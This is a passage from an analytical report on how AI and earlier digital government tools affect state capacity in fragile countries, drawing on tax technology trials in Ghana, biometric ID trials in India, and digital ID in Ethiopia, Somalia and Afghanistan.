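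A back-office tool therefore needs people to check its decisions as well as good records. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of working AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over a decade. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. Their organisation, the Eticas Foundation, audited a national system in Latin America that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risks, and found that in practice it detected poverty.

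| | Frontline tools | Back-office tools |
|---|---|---|
| Typical users | Teachers, nurses, taxpayers | A small team of specialists |
| Main cost | Each additional user | Setting up data and systems |
| Main needs | Devices, connectivity, training, local languages | Good records, data sharing, oversight |
| Typical failure | Staff stop using the tool or work around it | One error affects people across the country |

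The World Bank advises agencies to choose AI projects that suit their existing systems. An agency that still works partly on paper should start with proven tools for a specific job, or with general tools for low-risk tasks such as translation. An agency with established digital records can adapt existing models to its own data, and only the most advanced should consider building new ones. Governments have a reason to skip these steps, because a national language model attracts more attention than an accurate land register. If a ministry still keeps its files on paper, analysts have good reason to doubt that a flagship AI project there will raise capacity.

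### When rulers do not want the capacity

Some governments do not want to collect more tax, contrary to the assumption so far. A working tax office can pursue the president's friends, and whoever takes power next will inherit it.

The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson brought together their models of this problem in *Pillars of Prosperity* (2011). A ruler who builds the power to tax pays for it now, but a rival may end up using it. To illustrate the incentive, suppose a country has two groups of equal size, and a new tax system would take $100 from each. The group in power keeps $160 of the $200 and leaves $40 for the other.

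If the ruling group sees a 30% chance of losing power before the money arrives, it can expect to receive $124 on average (0.7 × $160 + 0.3 × $40) for the $100 it pays, so the system is worth having. If the chance of losing power is 70%, it can expect only $76 and would be better off without the system, even if somebody else built it for free.

Besley and Persson identify two conditions that make rulers more willing to invest in fiscal capacity. One is institutions that force whoever governs to share revenue fairly, so that a group loses less when it leaves power. The other is a strong common interest, such as defence against a foreign enemy, which makes the groups in and out of power both want the revenue. Countries with frequent changes of power, few limits on rulers and no shared purpose have the weakest incentive to invest, and many fragile states are among them.

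AI lowers the cost of a tax system but does not change who will control it. In the example, a ruler who expects to lose power would refuse the system even if it were free. A lack of political will is therefore a harder limit than a lack of equipment, because cheaper technology does not make a ruler more willing.

Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) similarly argues that AI tax tools achieve little unless leaders are willing to enforce the law against powerful people, and that such tools depend on strong institutions and do not create them. It also notes that AI can make it cheaper to watch and control citizens. A ruler may therefore adopt AI for policing but neglect it for tax collection, so that coercive capacity grows while extractive capacity does not.

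The theory has limits. Rulers who need money to pay soldiers may accept a stronger tax office despite the risk, and officials sometimes build capacity without much attention from rulers. AI could make some rulers more eager to enforce taxes if it let them pursue their rivals' businesses and spare their own.

### Telling a missing complement from missing will

An AI tool may sit unused because it lacks a complement, because the government is unwilling to use it, or because it is not worth using. The World Bank notes that shops in poor countries rarely install automatic checkouts because cashiers cost less than the equipment, and a ministry with low-paid clerks may reasonably make the same choice. An analyst should rule out this last explanation first by comparing the full cost of the tool with the cost of the staff who do the job now.

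Comparing cases within one office is probably the best way to separate the other two explanations. Suppose a tax office collects from 40% of the small shops it bills but only 4% of the large firms whose owners have ties to the ruling party. The same staff, software and courts handle both groups, so a shortage of any of them would not easily explain the difference. Large firms also hire better lawyers, so the fairest comparison is with large firms that have no such ties. If the office collects from few people of any kind, or mostly fails in districts far from a road, a missing complement is more likely.

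Another method is to see what changes when a government gets an input it lacked. If a donor pays for vehicles and the share of buildings that inspectors visit rises, transport was the problem. If the share doesn't change, transport was not the main problem. Analysts should track the result for several years, because an early improvement may fade.

Governments can also reveal what limits them when they don't take steps that cost little compared with buying software, such as publishing a report or letting two ministries share a list. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that AI audits are scarce mainly because of a lack of funding, since no major funder or regulator requires them and people develop auditing skills when there is paid demand for them. Their organisation carries out audits, so it would gain from such funding. But some of their evidence points to a lack of will, in cases where more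 auditors would not have helped. Eticas completed two audits of national systems in Latin America that have never been published, and Amnesty International could not get access to a system in the Indian state of Telangana that it wanted to audit.

A shortage can result from a political choice. A minister who wants to protect friends can leave the audit unit without staff instead of forbidding an investigation, and to an outsider this looks like poverty. Comparing budgets across the government helps tell the two apart. If the tax inspectors have had no fuel for three years while the police unit that watches the opposition has new vehicles, the fuel shortage is probably deliberate.

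## Learning from e-government

Governments have been computerising their offices for about three decades, and the results are the closest precedent for what AI may do. By 2014, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* (2016), 190 countries had automated their financial management, 179 their customs and 159 their tax administration. Rich and poor countries differed least in these back-office systems and most in online services for the public. Weak states had therefore bought much of the same software as strong ones, but had different experiences after installing it.

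### How often the projects failed

In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003), a University of Manchester paper, Richard Heeks concluded that 35% of such projects were total failures, 50% were partial failures and 15% were successes. A total failure is a system that a government never puts into use or abandons at once. A partial failure misses its main goals or has serious unwanted effects. In a success, most of the groups involved get what they mainly wanted, without serious unwanted effects. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) reproduces Heeks's figures.

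Heeks blamed "design-reality gaps," the differences between what a project's design assumes and the conditions where it is used. A hypothetical payment system might assume that clerks enter each invoice the day it arrives, even though their office has electricity only three days a week.

The 35/50/15 split is an estimate, but other writers have repeated it with more authority than it deserves. The magazine Governance Now attributed it to "a World Bank study". The World Bank did publish a similar split in 2016, with about 30% total failures and fewer than 20% successes, but it drew partly on Heeks's later work, so its split doesn't independently confirm his figures. The Bank called the evidence limited and listed its sources as surveys of officials, audit reports and country cases. None of these is a random sample. Auditors may focus on projects in trouble, and officials may rate their own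 too generously.

The definitions also raise the failure rate. A tax system that doubled revenue but let inspectors extort more from shopkeepers would count as a partial failure. The University of Manchester's *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales* points out that a programme may look like a failure now but a success ten years later.

The World Bank's ratings of its own projects are more favorable. It rated 27% of roughly 530 information technology projects from 1995 to 2015 moderately unsatisfactory or worse, about the same share as for all its projects. But it rated only 35% satisfactory or better, compared with 56% of all its projects. The remaining 38% or so were rated "moderately satisfactory", and Heeks might well have called them partial failures. Estimates of the failure rate can therefore range from about a quarter to 85%, depending on who judges and what they count as failure.

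E-government projects fail in rich countries too. The University of Manchester briefing classed the British health service's £12.4 billion computer programme as a partial failure, and a survey cited by the World Bank found that 18% of American government IT projects succeeded, compared with 59% in retail. A high failure rate in poor countries is therefore weak evidence about the gap between states.

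The better evidence on the gap comes from the World Bank, whose digital projects were rated higher in countries with stronger institutions, even after its researchers adjusted for economic growth and each project's length and size. This is a correlation, the ratings are the Bank's own, and results varied a good deal within countries. Failure probably also hurts weak states more. In a review of more than 1,400 public technology projects, one in six ran 200% over budget. Rich governments can absorb an overrun that large, but poor ones may not be able to.

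### The argument about analog complements

The 2016 report's explanation is that digital technology needs "analog complements": regulations that let businesses compete, people with the right skills, and institutions that answer to the public. According to its chapter on public services, software can stand in for weak institutions in routine tasks that are easy to monitor, such as paying cash transfers or issuing licences. But in tasks that call for judgement, such as teaching or managing an office, it only adds to whatever institutions a country already has.

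The World Bank sorts services by whether citizens have a reason to check them, whether staff can follow a standard procedure, and whether anyone can measure the result and trace it to a particular official. For example, a household knows at once that its water is off and which company is responsible, but parents can't easily tell whether a child reads badly because of the teacher.

On this account, computerisation should help weak states catch up in routine services and leave them further behind in others. But electronic tax filing has had very mixed results, even though filing a return is one of the most routine government tasks. The World Bank's explanation is that tax reforms often conflict with the interests of elites. If so, an analyst needs to know who benefits from the old system as well as how routine the task is.

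### Finding taxpayers and taking their returns

The clearest experiment on tax comes from Ghana, where collectors often struggle to find the owners of the properties they bill. Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues (2022), in *Technology and Tax Capacity*, surveyed every local government in the country and found that those using more technology billed, collected and enforced more property tax. Better-run governments may buy more technology, so the researchers then ran a trial in one large municipality, randomly choosing which collectors would get a new tablet tool for locating owners. The sample was 8,120 homes and businesses, according to *Improving local tax collection through technology in Ghana* by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

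Collectors with the tool delivered 27% more bills than those without it and brought in 103% more money, so each delivered bill yielded about 60% more on average (2.03 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.6). The tool improved only the first step, finding the owner, but it saved the collectors time. Dzansi and colleagues attribute the extra revenue to how the collectors chose to use that time. This is good news for weak states, because a gain at one step spread to the next without a separate reform.

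The IGC's *The promise and pitfall of technology* reports that the tool also appears to have helped collectors extract bribes, particularly from poorer households. The evidence also comes from only one municipality. A University of Manchester account of government computing lists "replication failures", successful pilots that nobody can reproduce on a larger scale, among the standard ways such projects go wrong.

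Ghana's collectors had good reason to use their new tool, but officials who profit from contact with taxpayers have reason to dislike electronic filing, which reduces that contact. World Bank researchers studied firms in Europe and Central Asia before and after governments introduced electronic filing. Where firms could both file and pay online, the chance of a visit from tax officials fell by 13% on average. Online filing alone had no effect on visits.

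Results varied widely by country. In Belarus, inspections fell, and the time a business needed to prepare and pay its taxes dropped from 987 hours to 183. The government had also simplified the tax code and set up help for taxpayers. In Tajikistan, firms could choose whether to file online, and few did. They doubted the system was secure, inspectors kept pestering them, and inspections increased. Uganda's electronic forms were more complicated than the paper ones, and firms had to file both, so paying tax took longer than before.

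These are comparisons over time, not experiments. A simpler tax code would have saved Belarusian firms time even if they had still filed on paper, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the software. The same problem applies to South Africa. Online returns there rose from 40,000 in 2006 to more than 2 million in 2009, but the tax authority was also simplifying its rules and adding revenue targets to its managers' performance reviews.

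The evidence from procurement is less favorable to the lifeline claim. When governments in the same region let firms bid for contracts online, competition increased only in the richer countries, and on average firms were as likely as before to be asked for a bribe.

### Payments and complaints

J-PAL's *The Evidence Effect* describes an evaluation in India of an app that showed officials where wage payments had got stuck in a national work programme. Delays fell significantly, most of all in the areas that had performed worst. In another Indian programme, a call centre phoned farmers to ask whether their government payments had arrived. This cheap check also improved delivery.

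Pakistan's Punjab province tried something similar for 16 services, including property registration, but had problems with its own staff. From 2012 a government call centre contacted more than 7 million people who had used these services, and about a million replied. But the officials being monitored recorded the phone numbers, and for property registration, where petty bribery is common, 40% of the numbers were invalid. The government took more than 6,000 disciplinary actions, nearly all of them warnings or apologies, because civil service rules protect staff from harsher penalties.

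The Indian state of Karnataka opened more than 800 rural service centres where people could get certificates, ration cards and land records in one place. Compared with ordinary offices, the centres saved people 3.4 visits and 23 days of waiting, and halved their chance of being asked for a bribe. Other Indian states copied the idea with less success. Where petty corruption was more common, the centres offered fewer services, and the services left out tended to be those that officials could take bribes for.

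Nairobi's water company did much better with a complaints system called MajiVoice. Monthly complaints rose from about 400 to 3,000, but the share that staff resolved also rose, from 46% to 94%, and the time to resolve them fell by 90%. Managers could see which employee had each complaint and used the data in deciding staff bonuses. Unlike Punjab's call centre, the company controlled both the complaint data and the consequences for staff.

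### Staff who don't turn up

Phones can help detect absent staff by recording a photograph or thumbprint, but digital monitoring of teachers had opposite results in two fragile states, Niger and Haiti. In Niger, where a charity had hired the teachers on contract, monitoring by mobile phone was enough to improve their effort and their pupils' learning. In Haiti, the government had not paid its teachers for months. They resented the monitoring as one more injustice, and the experiment failed.

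A phone app for health inspectors in Pakistan replaced paper records, doubled inspections of rural clinics and reduced absence among doctors. J-PAL notes that it worked best where health officials faced less political pressure to protect doctors. A similar scheme in Karnataka had little effect because the government could not or would not enforce the penalties. Weak enforcement seems to be common in India. The World Bank reports that monitoring improved health workers' attendance but that many local governments never used the data to act against absentees, sometimes because civil service rules made doing so cumbersome and sometimes for political reasons.

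Even perfect teacher attendance would not ensure that classes are taught. In a survey of Tanzanian public schools, 67% of the teachers who had come to school were not in their classrooms.

| Tool | Who could blunt it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for finding property owners, Ghana | Collectors, who gained from using it | Collections doubled, and bribes appear to have risen |
| Online tax filing, Tajikistan | Inspectors, and firms that could stay on paper | Few firms used it and inspections rose |
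| Calls to service users, Punjab | Officials who wrote down the phone numbers | 40% of numbers invalid in property registration |
| Teacher monitoring, Niger | Contract teachers working for a charity | Better teaching and learning |
| Teacher monitoring, Haiti | Unpaid government teachers | Failure |
| Health-worker attendance, Karnataka | Officials responsible for penalties | Little effect |

### What happened in fragile states

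Fragile states have bought core systems too. Among those that answered the World Bank's 2022 survey, more than half reported working systems for public finance, tax, customs, payroll and debt. These systems are a foundation to build on, although the figures don't measure how much of the government each one serves or how well it runs.

Keeping the systems running is harder. The World Bank's *GovTech in Fragile and Conflict Situations* (2023) draws on interviews with 32 Bank staff who had worked on such projects. Governments cancel or delay repairs because they have no budget for running costs, no trained technicians or no way to import spare parts, and sometimes because nobody can reach the site safely. Some officials have to go to another ministry to find a computer they can log in on.

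Donors add to the trouble by competing with one another and paying for systems that can't exchange data. They also hire the few local specialists, who then build parallel systems with weak links to the government's own. Large technology contracts attract kickbacks, and suppliers who know far more than their customers can sell them larger systems than they need. In Kosovo, which has some of the best digital systems of any country on the Bank's fragile list, only 12% of agency heads said they had the resources and capacity to carry out the national e-government strategy.

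Money explains only part of this. The World Bank's *Accelerating Digital Transformation in Fragile and Conflict Affected Situations* (2025) notes that fragile states trail countries with similar incomes, and the 2023 report found a bigger difference among upper-middle-income countries than among low-income ones.

Somalia is the most encouraging case. Since 2015 the federal government and five member states have run their public accounts on cloud services. The data is stored on a provider's computers elsewhere, so officials do not have to guard a server room or find spare parts. The federal government also posts its budget results every month. But the subscription still has to be paid, and the World Bank has supported the system throughout, so Somalia has not yet shown that it can maintain it alone.

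When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government adapted its phone app so that displaced people could register and receive benefits without carrying papers. It could do this quickly because it had built the app and the records behind it before the invasion.

It is uncertain how many systems survive after a donor leaves. The interviews show why systems break down but not how often, and staff who run projects may judge their own work favorably. The closest thing to a count is the decline in payroll and personnel systems that the World Bank recorded between 2022 and 2025, mostly in fragile settings.

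### Judging a new tool in advance

These cases suggest what an analyst should ask when a government announces a new system.

The first question is who can disable the system. Officials can usually do this without shutting it down, by entering false phone numbers, granting exemptions, leaving a service out or keeping the paper route open. The analyst should therefore find out who enters the data, who approves exceptions and whether the old procedure still exists. A rising share of invalid entries or manual overrides is an early warning, especially if it is highest in the services where officials collect bribes. Karnataka made its procurement portal harder to avoid by amending the law to require all departments to use it and by running it from the chief minister's office. But a system that relies on a powerful patron may lose support when that patron is replaced.

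Analysts should next establish who loses income and whether those people have protectors. A minister can overrule poorly connected clerks more easily than doctors with friends in the ruling party, so the same app can work in one district and fail in the next. Analysts should therefore ask for results by district, because a national average will hide these differences. Members of the public may also lose money, like the poorer households in Ghana who apparently paid larger bribes.

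After a grant ends, the government has to pay to run the system itself. Suppose a donor spends $10 million on a tax system that costs $1.5 million a year to run, and the ministry's whole technology budget is $400,000. The system will start to fail within a year or so of the grant ending, however good it is. The analyst should check whether the national budget has a line for licences, electricity, repairs and staff. The World Bank says that buyers in fragile states often don't get a clear account of these costs, so a missing figure is a bad sign.

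### How far the record applies to AI

The Indian model for detecting paper firms is some evidence that AI could repeat this history. According to J-PAL's *AI for social good*, 53% of the firms it flagged were fake, compared with 38% under the usual method, but tax collection did not improve. As with the attendance data from Karnataka, better information did not lead to more enforcement. AI may also provoke more resistance than earlier software because it threatens officials' jobs as well as their bribes, and J-PAL lists how to prevent staff from undermining it as an open question.

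Advanced AI could produce a better outcome than e-government did, partly because it can do work that older software could not. In 2016 the World Bank put teaching, policing and management largely beyond the reach of computers because nobody could write a "user manual" for them. Generative AI can deal with many requests that no manual foresaw, so the old boundary between routine work and judgement is out of date. AI can also be used without a large public technology project, and only 13% of such projects succeeded in the American-based data that the Bank cites. A nurse, for example, can put questions to an AI tool on a phone she already owns. The Bank's 2016 review rated giving people information as the most effective use of technology.

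The second argument is persuasive for tools that help somebody who already wants to do the job. It is much weaker for tools whose results an official has to use against a colleague, a patron or a source of income. For those tools, the e-government record probably applies almost unchanged. Collecting tax, paying contractors and disciplining staff mostly fall into this latter group. AI may well give a fragile state better-informed nurses and farmers years before it gives the government a tax office that can collect from a minister's cousin.

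## Learning from digital ID

Digital ID is the part of e-government closest to AI, because software that matches fingerprints or faces is a form of predictive AI. Some of the most fragile states already use such software. A digital ID can also help other AI tools determine whether a name on the payroll and a name on the pension list belong to the same person, which they often cannot do in these states.

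### How a digital ID system works

Digital ID starts with enrolment, when an official records a person's name, date of birth, photograph and fingerprints, and sometimes scans their irises. The equipment captures fingerprints well but can't verify the name or birth date. Where birth records are good, the official can check them. Elsewhere, somebody has to vouch for the applicant. In Capital Newspaper's *FaydaVerse Expands Beyond National ID Registration* (2026), an official of Ethiopia's ID programme says that applicants without documents can bring witnesses, and that 40% of Ethiopians have no proof of identity. Somalia relies partly on elders, who reportedly have to register as guarantors with the interior ministry. According to *Application process and identity verification*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), people displaced within Somalia have few registered elders to vouch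 for them.

Poor birth records therefore lead to lasting errors at enrolment. A pension office that relies on the ID uses whatever birth date the official wrote down, and correcting it can be expensive. ISER's *Centre Human Rights in Uganda’s Digital National Identification System* (2026), a statement by a Ugandan rights group, reports that some corrections cost up to $57, in a country where the poverty line is about $1 a day.

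The second step is removing duplicates. The system compares each new person's fingerprints with those of everyone already on file, to stop anyone from enrolling twice. This gets harder as the file grows. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a billion comparisons. When 50 million people are on file, each new applicant has about a 5% chance of a false match, so officials have to examine about one application in 20 by hand. Systems reduce the error rate by using all ten fingers, and often the irises too. A central data centre does the matching, so a village with no signal can send its records later. Poor power and networks delay this step but rarely prevent it.

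The third step, authentication, happens when a person claims a payment, and the system only has to compare that person with one record. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) describes an offline version in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The claimant puts a card into a handheld device, which picks one of ten fingers at random to scan and compares the scan with the record on the card. If they match, the agent hands over the cash and the device prints a receipt.

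An online version sends the scan to a central server, so the power, the signal and the server all have to work while the claimant waits. Worn or dirty fingers cause failures in both versions. In a survey in Rajasthan, fewer than a quarter of claimants succeeded at the first attempt, although about 96% did within four. Of those refused rations because of a failed match, 70% had to come back the next day.

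The last step links the ID to other registers, such as a ration list, a tax file or a bank account. Somebody has to find each person's entry in the register and add the ID number, and this goes wrong when the register is out of date or spells the name differently. People whose entries are not linked can lose their benefits even though they have an ID and their fingerprints scan.

A digital ID does not establish who deserves a benefit. If a survey wrongly classed a family as well off, checking its fingerprints won't correct the mistake. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) separates identity fraud, in which an official claims money in the name of someone absent or invented, from quantity fraud, in which an official gives a real person less than they are due. Fingerprint checks can stop identity fraud but do little against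 a shopkeeper who scans a customer's finger and hands over four kilos of rice when the customer is owed five.

### The same idea in two Indian states

Muralidharan and colleagues tested biometric payments in two large trials. In each, a state government introduced the system to subdistricts in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group.

| | Andhra Pradesh, 2010–2012 | Jharkhand, from 2016 |
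|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages from a public work scheme, and pensions | Subsidised food rations |
| Scale | 157 subdistricts, 19 million people | 132 subdistricts in 10 districts |
| Check | Smartcard, offline | Aadhaar, India's national biometric ID, mostly online |
| People who couldn't use the check | Paid against a paper list | No effective manual alternative |
| Leakage in comparison areas | 30.8% of wages, 6% of pensions | About 20% of ration value |
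| Effect on leakage | Fell by 41% for wages and nearly half for pensions | None from the checks alone |
| Effect on claimants | Earned 24% more from the scheme | About 10% less for those without a linked ID |
| Effect on government spending | None | None at first, then a sharp fall |

In Andhra Pradesh, the official who recorded how much work people had done often also kept their savings books and collected their wages in bulk. If a labourer had earned 100 rupees, the official might report 150 and pay out 90. Most of the theft was over-reporting, which the labourer never saw. Under the new system, a bank's local agent paid workers directly after checking their fingerprints. The official could still exaggerate the work but could no longer collect the extra money.

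Workers also got their wages 5.8 to 10 days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. The share of households that got any work from the scheme rose by 7.1 percentage points from 42%, probably because officials arranged more work once they could no longer bill for work that was never done. The reduction in wage leakage was worth about $38.5 million a year, over nine times the cost of the system.

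Only about half of payments used Smartcards after two years, yet the researchers found no sign that the poorest people lost out. They attribute the faster payments to the village agents and the lower leakage to the fingerprint checks. These explanations are less certain than the overall results, because the trial did not randomise the agents and the checks separately.

In Jharkhand, the ration dealer both scanned the customer's finger and weighed out the grain. Much of the leakage probably came from dealers giving customers less grain than they were owed, which the scan could not prevent. On their own, the fingerprint checks did not change the average value of food people received or the amount that leaked, but they caused more wasted trips to the shop. When the checks began, about 23% of beneficiaries had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card. A one-time password sent by text message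 was supposed to be the backup, but many claimants had no phone that the system recognised.

Leakage fell only in a second stage, when the government used the scanners' records to cut each dealer's supply. A dealer who had handed out 70 of his 100 kilos in one month would receive 70 for the next. In July 2017, the first month of these cuts, the value of the rice and wheat the government sent out fell by 31%. The researchers estimate that about 70% of the cut came out of leakage and 30% out of legitimate customers' rations. The chance that a household received no rice or wheat rose by 10 percentage points.

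Much of this harm came from an accounting mistake. The government cut dealers' new grain supplies to account for unclaimed grain going back 8 to 10 months, but many dealers had already sold that grain or let it spoil, so they had too little for their customers. Complaints from dealers and customers led the government to suspend the cuts. It later resumed them, reconciling the accounts every month or two. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point.

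Drèze et al. reply in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that the researchers' summary of the Jharkhand results is misleading. They argue that the reform brought "pain without gain" and that the short episode of supply cuts barely changes that. Both sides agree that the fingerprint checks alone harmed some claimants and didn't reduce leakage. They disagree about how much credit the reform deserves for savings from a policy that the government soon suspended.

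### Why one system can help one state and harm another

The effect of ID checks depends heavily on how many genuine claimants they refuse. In a hypothetical case, a state makes 1,000,000 payments, of which 100,000 are fraudulent, and its ID checks stop 60,000 of the fraudulent ones. If the checks also refuse 3% of the 900,000 genuine claimants, 27,000 people lose out. If they refuse 10%, 90,000 do.

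| | 3% refused | 10% refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments stopped | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Genuine claimants refused | 27,000 | 90,000 |
| Total payments stopped | 87,000 | 150,000 |
| Share of stopped payments that were fraudulent | 69% | 40% |

If the system refuses more than about 6.7% of honest claimants (60,000 ÷ 900,000), it turns away more honest people than fraudulent claims. Many people would set the limit lower, because losing a ration hurts a hungry family more than a stolen ration costs the treasury.

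A finance ministry that looked only at its own spending would see payments fall by 8.7% in the first state and 15% in the second, and might wrongly conclude that the system worked better in the second. Muralidharan and colleagues note that officials often present lower spending as proof of lower leakage. In Andhra Pradesh, spending did not change, and only household surveys showed that more of the money was reaching workers.

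A manual fallback can bring the second state's results close to the first's. If village officials vouched for two-thirds of the people refused in error, the number of genuine claimants losing out would fall from 90,000 to 30,000. The officials would also let some fraud through, but even if they approved 10,000 false claims, the checks would still stop 50,000. The fallback needs officials whom the government can trust, and a weak state may have few of them.

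Actual refusal rates are hard to find. A 2019 survey across India, which Muralidharan and colleagues review, found that 2.5% of respondents had lost access to a key welfare service because of Aadhaar. In each of the main schemes, other obstacles excluded more people than Aadhaar did (3.2% against 1.5% for rations). Rates varied between groups, and homeless people were among those most often excluded. LibTech India's *Report on 2 day consultation on Aadhaar* (2026) describes continuing exclusion in rural and tribal areas, which the campaigners blame on biometric failures, faulty equipment and weak complaint systems. Their cases are evidence that the problem persists, but they don't measure how common it is.

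#### Design or capacity

Jharkhand's government is much weaker than that of Andhra Pradesh. One index of governance ranked them 17th and third among 19 Indian states. Muralidharan and colleagues think the two states' results differed mainly for political reasons, whereas a supporter of the divergence claim would point to this gap in governance. They note that Jharkhand put scanners in more than 90% of shops within six months, much faster than Andhra Pradesh did. In their view, Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve payments for claimants, so it moved slowly and let people without cards collect their money. Jharkhand wanted to save money and made the checks compulsory before everyone was ready.

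Their explanation fits the details of both trials, but the states differed in too many ways for two cases to settle the question. Jharkhand's fast rollout is good evidence that it could distribute machines, but weaker evidence that it could have run a fallback in thousands of villages. Andhra Pradesh had been working on its system since 2006. The trial took place in 8 of its 23 districts, where banks had made very little progress by late 2009, after the government had brought in banks that had succeeded elsewhere. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* acknowledges that other states may struggle to copy Andhra Pradesh, which had more administrative capacity than many of its peers. A fragile state could probably copy the more generous rules at once, but would find it harder to reproduce the years of correcting mistakes.

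### Coverage in fragile states

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*, down from 850 million in 2021 and just over 1 billion in 2017. Over half are children whose births were never registered. In Sub-Saharan Africa about 80% of adults have an ID, up from 72% in 2017, but the share is still below 70% in nine countries there. In some countries women are less likely than men to have an ID, and the gap reaches 20 percentage points in Niger.

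Ethiopia, which is on the World Bank's list of conflict-affected states, has one of the largest new digital ID programmes, Fayda. It has spread quickly, though more slowly than planned. In March 2026 the Bank's *Ethiopia Digital ID for Inclusion and Services Project* (2026) reported over 39 million registrations and projected 90 million by September. The total was near 50 million by early August, according to allAfrica's *Faydaverse Ushers in New Era of Ethiopia's Digital Sovereignty and Inclusive Growth* (2026). At the start of November the programme reported just over 52 million, and growth had slowed to less than a million a month.

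The shortfall is probably largest in the countryside. Registration has gone furthest in cities such as Addis Ababa, and in March the $54 million contract for agents to enrol remote communities was still awaiting approval. Yet the ID is becoming compulsory. Kana Television's *What is FaydaVerse* reports that the central bank wants every bank account linked to a Fayda number by December 2026. An official of the programme told Capital Newspaper that the ID should become compulsory only after people have access to it, which is also the main lesson from Jharkhand.

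Linking Fayda to other registers could add more to Ethiopia's governing capacity than registering people does. Officials are using it to find duplicate taxpayer numbers, connect farmers with land records and clean the list for the rural safety-net programme. By August, institutions had carried out more than 160 million identity checks. That figure measures use, and it is still unknown whether Ethiopia collects more tax or loses less aid as a result. The Bank's reviewers urged the programme to ensure its investments produce real benefits.

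Phones are a less reliable backup than they seem. According to Capital Newspaper's *Ethiopia’s digital reforms outpace adoption as African peers pull ahead* (2026), the mobile industry's trade body found that 72% of Eastern Africans live within reach of mobile broadband but don't use mobile internet. Only 22% use it on their own device. A system whose backup is an app or a text message would fail many of the people most likely to need that backup, as happened in Jharkhand.

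Somalia is much further behind. Its ID authority, NIRA, had registered over 1.4 million people as of March 2026, according to the authority's slides. That is 7% of the president's goal of 20 million, which Garowe Online reports in *Somali president vows to overhaul passport system*. The authority estimated that it was $14 million short of what it needed to expand registration in 2026, according to UNDP's *Driving digital transformation in Somalia*. The ID is also little used. Banks, the main users, had run just over 23,000 electronic checks by March, roughly one for every 60 people registered.

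The federal government has nonetheless made the card compulsory for passports, domestic flights and bank transactions, according to the EUAA. It also plans to connect public services to the ID through a single platform by March 2027 (Macdonald, 2026, *Somalia plans unified digital government platform built around national ID*). In April the World Bank team supporting the programme was unsure whether anyone was registering displaced people. Displaced people are among the Somalis who most need aid, and requiring the card for aid would exclude them first.

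Political disputes limit the programme as much as lack of money does. The regional governments of Puntland and Jubbaland refused to adopt the ID because the federal government had not consulted them, and tighter federal rules in mid-2026 again raised the question of whether Puntland would take part. Joining a national register implies accepting one government's authority over everyone on it, so regions that dispute that authority have reason to stay out.

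### When the data changes hands

The Indian trials assume that the government that collects the data will keep it. In a fragile state, that is a risky assumption.

Foreign governments paid for several biometric systems in Afghanistan before the Taliban took power in August 2021. One was the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, which the defence and interior ministries used to pay soldiers and police. It was meant to stop commanders from drawing wages for nonexistent "ghost soldiers", a reform much like Andhra Pradesh's Smartcards. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that the system held about half a million records with at least 40 fields each, including the names of relatives and of the tribal elders who had vouched for each recruit. After the takeover, these payroll records amounted to a list of people who had fought the Taliban, along with their families and guarantors.

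The Taliban also captured handheld scanners that American forces had used to identify people, but these gave limited access because most of the data was on remote servers. The US Defense Department told the magazine that it had acted to keep sensitive data out of the Taliban's hands and that the data was not at risk of misuse, but gave no details. The payroll system belonged to the Afghan ministries. In March 2022 Human Rights Watch published a former military commander's account of the Taliban taking his fingerprints and scanning his irises in detention. It is still unclear how many of the old records the Taliban can open, or how often they have used them to find someone.

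Rohingya refugees' data reached the government they had fled without any change of government in Bangladesh. Hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled to Bangladesh in 2017 to escape a campaign of killing by Myanmar's army. From 2018, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered them and issued the cards they needed to receive aid. Human Rights Watch reported in June 2021 that Bangladesh had given Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who might return.

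UNHCR replied that staff had asked refugees separately whether Bangladesh could share their data with Myanmar, and that those who refused received the same aid. Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and all but one said staff had told them only that they had to register to get aid. Their receipts, which were in English, had a box recording consent. One man who could read English said his box was ticked "yes" although nobody had asked him. Twenty-four interviews cannot establish what happened to hundreds of thousands of people, but the right to refuse offers little protection to refugees who believe they will lose their food if they use it.

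Both cases show a conflict in the design of digital ID. A card that stores its owner's fingerprints can authenticate a payment without a central file that someone could seize. But removing duplicate enrolments requires everyone's biometrics in one place, and it is also the step that works best where power and networks are poor. A government can reduce the danger by storing fingerprints separately from information about jobs, relatives and religion, and by deleting the names of witnesses and elders once enrolment is complete. Linking the ID to many registers increases the danger, because each link lets whoever controls the system learn more about a person from a single fingerprint.

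## Learning from exports of surveillance technology

Digital ID lets a government identify people, and surveillance systems help its police track their movements. States that the OECD classes as fragile, including Nigeria, Uganda and Mozambique, have bought surveillance systems. If these systems work there, AI could strengthen coercive capacity while tax and pension offices stay as weak as before.

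### What a "safe city" package contains

Suppliers usually sell the equipment as a "safe city" package. According to the Institute of Development Studies' *Safety and regulating risks*, a package often includes thousands of cameras that recognise faces and number plates, plus a control room where police can follow people around the city. African governments typically buy 2,000 to 5,000 cameras, according to ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command. The software can check a face against identity registers, driving licences and phone records, so a national digital ID makes the cameras more useful to the police.

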